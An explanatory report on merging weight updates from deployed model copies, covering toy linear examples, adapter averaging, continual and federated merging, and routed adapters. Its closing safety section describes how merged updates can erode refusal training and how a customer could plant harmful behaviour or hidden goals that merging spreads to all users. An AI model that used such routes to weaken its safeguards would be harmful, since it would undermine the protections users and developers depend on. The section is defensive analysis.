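A model with three weights can illustrate how lessons from two deployments combine or conflict, though it is not evidence about language models. It multiplies each number in the input (1, a, b) by a separate weight and adds the results. The value of a is 1 in deployment A and 0 elsewhere, and b is 1 in deployment B and 0 elsewhere. The first weight therefore affects the output in both deployments, while the second affects it only in A and the third only in B.

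Copy A is trained to output +1 in deployment A, and copy B is trained to output −1 in deployment B. If both copies start with all weights at zero, gradient descent takes copy A to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and copy B to (−0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding these weights gives (0, 0.5, −0.5), which produces an output of +0.5 in A and −0.5 in B. Both outputs have the correct sign but half the correct size. Doubling the sum gives (0, 1, −1), the same weights that joint training from zero would reach.

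Without the markers, both deployments have the same input, and the copies learn +1 and −1 for the same weight. The lessons cancel, and no shared merging coefficient can recover them. Joint training would fail too, because the model cannot give two different answers to the same input. A merged model can keep a local rule only if something in the input identifies the context, such as a customer's name in the system prompt.

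A marker is not always enough. If A teaches +3 instead of +1, copy A ends at (1.5, 1.5, 0).

| Method | Merged weights | Answer in A (should be +3) | Answer in B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (1, 1.5, −0.5) | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Doubled sum | (2, 3, −1) | +5 | +1 |
| TIES, without trimming | (1.5, 1.5, −0.5) | +3 | +1 |
| Joint training | (0.67, 2.33, −1.67) | +3 | −1 |

The larger update dominates the shared weight and overrides B's rule in B's deployment. TIES makes this worse because it discards B's change to that weight. If the updates are summed, B's answer has the wrong sign whenever the number learned from A is above 2. Separate coefficients of about 1.56 for A and 3.33 for B would reproduce the result of joint training, but the developer could find them only by testing the merged model in both deployments.

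### Tests with lessons learned separately

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the proposal. In the study, people worked with an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B to write research paper abstracts or make data visualisations. Five people in each field completed the same 20 tasks, correcting the agent's plans and output until they were satisfied. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter on each person's sessions, using direct preference optimisation to favour the final version over the agent's first attempt.

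They combined the lessons in three ways: averaging the five adapters, training one adapter on everyone's sessions, and asking a language model to merge written notes from the sessions. The scores measure how many of the users' criteria the agent's work met. A criterion is "shared" if more than 60% of the other users' lists also covered it, and "personal" otherwise. The table shows the change in percentage points from the original agent.

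| Method | Writing: shared | Writing: personal | Writing: overall | Visualisation: shared | Visualisation: personal | Visualisation: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged adapters | 0.0 | +3.2 | +1.0 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +3.1 |
| Pooled training | −4.7 | +3.5 | −2.3 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +3.3 |
| Merged notes | −4.4 | +1.3 | −2.7 | +2.9 | −0.5 | +1.1 |

Averaging did better than pooled training in writing and about as well in visualisation. This is encouraging, but the differences are small and the study reports no significance test for them. Pooled training was also a weak baseline in writing, where it made the agent worse. The lessons were unusually compatible too, because everyone in a field did the same tasks and shared about 70% of their criteria.

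Conflicts are more likely among the personal criteria. One user liked numbered lists, and another avoided them. Agents adapted to a single person gained 9.4 points on personal criteria in writing and 13.8 in visualisation, compared with 3.2 and 1.8 for the averaged adapters. The comparison is rough because the single-person figures come from other participants, whose agents learned during the sessions, while the adapters in the merging test learned from recorded sessions with an agent that did not change. It still suggests that averaging loses much of what is particular to each user. The merging test did not measure refusal.

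Merging did much worse when the lessons had little in common. In *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs*, Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B to read a request and name the most suitable of more than 2,000 public models. The examples came in four batches, each introducing hundreds of new models. They trained one adapter per batch and merged all four with equal weights. Of the three merging methods they tried, TIES did best.

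| Method | Exact model named | Model from the right field |
|---|---|---|
| TIES merge of separate adapters | 7.6% | 28.6% |
| Search of model descriptions, no training | 13.6% | 44.0% |
| Training on each batch in turn | 28.0% | 64.3% |
| The same, with 10% of earlier examples mixed in | 39.1% | 75.9% |
| Joint training | 43.1% | 79.3% |

The merge did worse than a search tool with no training. Each adapter had learned mostly different facts, so the adapters had little to reinforce in one another, and the strictest score gives no credit for a slightly wrong model name. A larger merging coefficient might have helped. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that merging works better for preferences that many users share than for facts that only one copy has learned.

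Developers' accounts from 2026 describe merging for other purposes. In the *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report*, the purpose is to combine skills. *ACLArena* describes Rio 3.5 Open, a 397-billion-parameter model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, whose developers merged two existing models and then applied on-policy distillation. Neither project merged copies that had learned from different customers. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

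### Merging in successive rounds

Lessons from deployments arrive over time, so a developer may want to add each one to a model that already contains earlier ones. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining*, propose a method that stores only the base model, the current merged model and the new expert. For each weight matrix, it removes the part of the new task vector that overlaps with the main directions of the existing merged update. It then adds the rest and rescales the total:

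new merged update = (λₜ₋₁ × old merged update + P(τₜ)) / λₜ

Here P(τₜ) is what remains of the new task vector in round t. The scaling factor λₜ keeps the merged update about as long as an average task vector. In practice λₜ grows roughly as √t, so after 20 rounds each lesson has about 22% of its original strength, compared with 5% in a plain average.

Removing the overlap protects earlier lessons but weakens later ones. In the linear example with targets of +1 and −1, merging A first and then adding what remains of B's update gives +1 in A but only −0.25 in B, before rescaling. Reversing the order gives −1 in B and +0.25 in A. Tang and colleagues found that average accuracy hardly changed across ten random orders, but the tasks that lost accuracy could still have differed from one order to another.

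They tested the method on image classifiers based on CLIP. These are the results for the largest version.

| Tasks | Separate experts | One model trained on each task in turn | Task arithmetic in rounds | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3% | 90.0% | 82.1% | 87.0% |
| 14 | 93.4% | 70.9% | 77.9% | 83.5% |
| 20 | 93.5% | 77.7% | 70.3% | 76.0% |

Projection consistently beat task arithmetic, but with 20 tasks it kept only 37% of the experts' improvement over the original model, which scored 65.6%. Qiu, Wu and Tan (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Continual Model Merging via Manifold-Aware Expert Evolution*, attribute this kind of decline to saturation, meaning that a model of fixed size has less and less room for updates that don't disturb earlier ones. Saturation is probably not the whole explanation, because in Ramesh and colleagues' tests with 20 image tasks, Iso-CTS, which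 merges all the experts at once, stayed far more accurate. LoRA adapters take little storage, so a developer could keep them all and repeat the whole merge whenever a new one arrives.

Another approach is to train each new copy from the latest merged model instead of the original base. Hickok (2025), in *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, calls this sequential merging. If θₜ₋₁ is the current model and θₜ* is the same model after training on a new task, the next version is

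θₜ = (1 − α)θₜ₋₁ + αθₜ*

Both models on the right already contain the earlier lessons, so averaging shrinks only the new change, by the factor α. Hickok compared this sequential merging with merging independent copies, using an image classifier that had to recognise six new kinds of object per task. The two methods did about equally well with two tasks, but sequential merging was about 5% ahead with 20. Its disadvantages for deployed agents are that each copy must wait for the previous one to finish, and that the developer would have to keep old data, because Hickok's version also replayed images from earlier tasks.

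Federated averaging avoids the wait by training many copies in parallel within each round. Engineers use it to train models across phones or organisations whose data must stay where they are. A server sends everyone the current model, each participant trains it briefly on local data and returns the new weights, and the server averages them:

θ_next = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + n_Kθ_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

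where n₁ is the number of examples that the first of K participants used. The server then sends out the average and the process repeats. Short rounds keep the result closer to joint training, as explained earlier, but they need more communication.

Repeated rounds can correct mistakes that a single merge cannot. In the linear example with targets of +3 and −1, suppose both copies train fully in every round and the server averages them equally.

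| Rounds | Answer in A (should be +3) | Answer in B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | +2.14 | −0.17 |
| 10 | +2.89 | −0.89 |

The first merge gets B wrong, but the error then shows up in B's own deployment, where further training counteracts it. By the third round the sign is right, and the answers keep approaching those of joint training. This works only if B keeps its examples or continues to supply new ones. If a lesson comes from a single incident, such as a rare equipment failure, the deployment won't supply new examples to correct the merge.

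### Keeping lessons separate

A developer can also leave the lessons unmerged. The simplest way is to keep a separate adapter for each customer and load it for that customer's requests. This prevents interference, but no customer benefits from what another customer's adapter has learned.

Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, instead choose adapters afresh for each request, without any extra training. They trained 260 adapters on different language tasks. When a request arrives, the system runs it once with all of them attached and measures how strongly each responds in the model's last block. If hᵢₙ is the hidden state entering that block and ΔWᵢ is adapter i's change to one of its matrices, the score is

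sᵢ = ‖ΔWᵢhᵢₙ‖

The system keeps the 20 adapters with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighting each by its share of the total score. A variant scores how concentrated the response is instead of how large. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, the two versions averaged 38.3% and 40.0%, compared with 27.3% for the base model. AdapterSoup, an older method that picks adapters whose training text is similar to the request and averages them equally, scored 42.5%.

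Choosing an adapter by the size of its response can favour larger updates, just as merging does. In the linear example with targets of +3 and −1, a request from B produces a response of 1.5 from A's adapter and −1 from B's, so the system would rank A's adapter first. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem with a score that measures how much of the hidden state lies within the input directions an expert uses, regardless of the expert's size. For the same request, A's adapter scores 0.5 and B's scores 1, which correctly ranks B's first. Their method also limits the number of experts by combining those whose main directions are very similar and keeping the rest separate.

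*ACLArena* compares routed adapters with merging on agent tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four stages (mathematics, web search, online retail and instruction following) and saved a version after each.

| Model | Mathematics | Search | Retail | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |
| Final version after all four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
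| Average of the four versions | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Routed adapters | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

This is a harsh test of merging because each of the four versions contained the changes from the stages before it. Averaging them kept the first stage's changes in full but only three quarters of the second's, half of the third's and a quarter of the last's. The routed adapters came close to the separate experts on everything except mathematics. Earlier supervised training on the experts' successful attempts helped them. A router can also easily tell mathematics from retail, but separating two customers who want the same task done differently would be harder.

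Agents can also share lessons as text. *XferAgent* (2026) keeps each agent's experiences in a store outside the weights. For each task, it selects relevant entries from the agent's own store and other agents' shared stores, combines those that are similar enough, and leaves the rest separate. The combined set lasts only for that task, so a bad match does no permanent damage. A developer can also read and delete entries, which is hard to do with weights. The disadvantage is that reading the entries uses input tokens. In Wang, Gandhi and colleagues' study, agents that had learned through their weights needed 63% fewer input tokens for writing and 88% fewer for visualisation than agents that relied on notes.

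### Safety after each merge

*ACLArena* models a training process in which safety training comes last, just before release. Later training on lessons from deployments can weaken it, as Qi and colleagues found with harmless fine-tuning data. Merging may dilute the lessons while preserving this damage. If ten copies each learn something different, a plain average keeps a tenth of each lesson, but if all ten have become less likely to refuse, the average keeps all of that loss.

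The log-odds model used earlier for diluted refusal gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose the original model refuses 88% of harmful requests (log-odds of +2) and the log-odds are 0.5 lower in each of the ten copies. The averaged model refuses 82%, the same as each copy. If the developer instead adds all ten updates at full strength to preserve the lessons, the log-odds fall to −3 and the model refuses only 5%. The developer would have little warning of this, because tests of the individual copies would show only a small decline in each.

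A customer could also deliberately teach a copy something harmful, which merging would spread to everyone. In the interview with Patel, Sutton called corruption "a big issue" for systems that absorb what their copies have learned, because the new material might contain viruses or "hidden goals". Before training on pooled records, developers can search them for suspicious examples. They can also test a copy before merging it, but a test may miss harmful behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

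The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that developers usually evaluate a model with frozen weights and then deploy that same model. If the weights keep changing, the evaluation no longer describes the model in use. Developers who merge in rounds can test each merged model as a new release, but those tests do not cover the copies that continue to learn between rounds.

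### Cost and privacy

*Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the usual alternative as retraining a model on everything it has already learned plus the new material, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to train on each new batch of data with a tenth of the earlier examples mixed in, as Bell and colleagues did with their system for recommending models. This used 47% less computation than retraining from scratch on all the data, and the system chose a model from the right field 80.7% of the time, compared with 85.7% after full retraining. They estimate that the method would save more than $170,000 a year at 50 times the scale of their test. Merging itself is cheaper still, but the developer must also pay to train every copy and test each merged model.

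Merging can keep customers' records on their own systems, but a copy trained on those records may still reveal some of them, because language models can memorise training text. Cryptographic methods can let a server compute the sum of many updates without access to any individual update, which is enough for plain averaging. But the developer then can't test each copy for lost refusals or planted behaviour, and ordinary TIES would not work because it compares individual updates. Choosing good merging coefficients also requires test cases from every deployment, and those cases may contain the information customers wanted to keep private.
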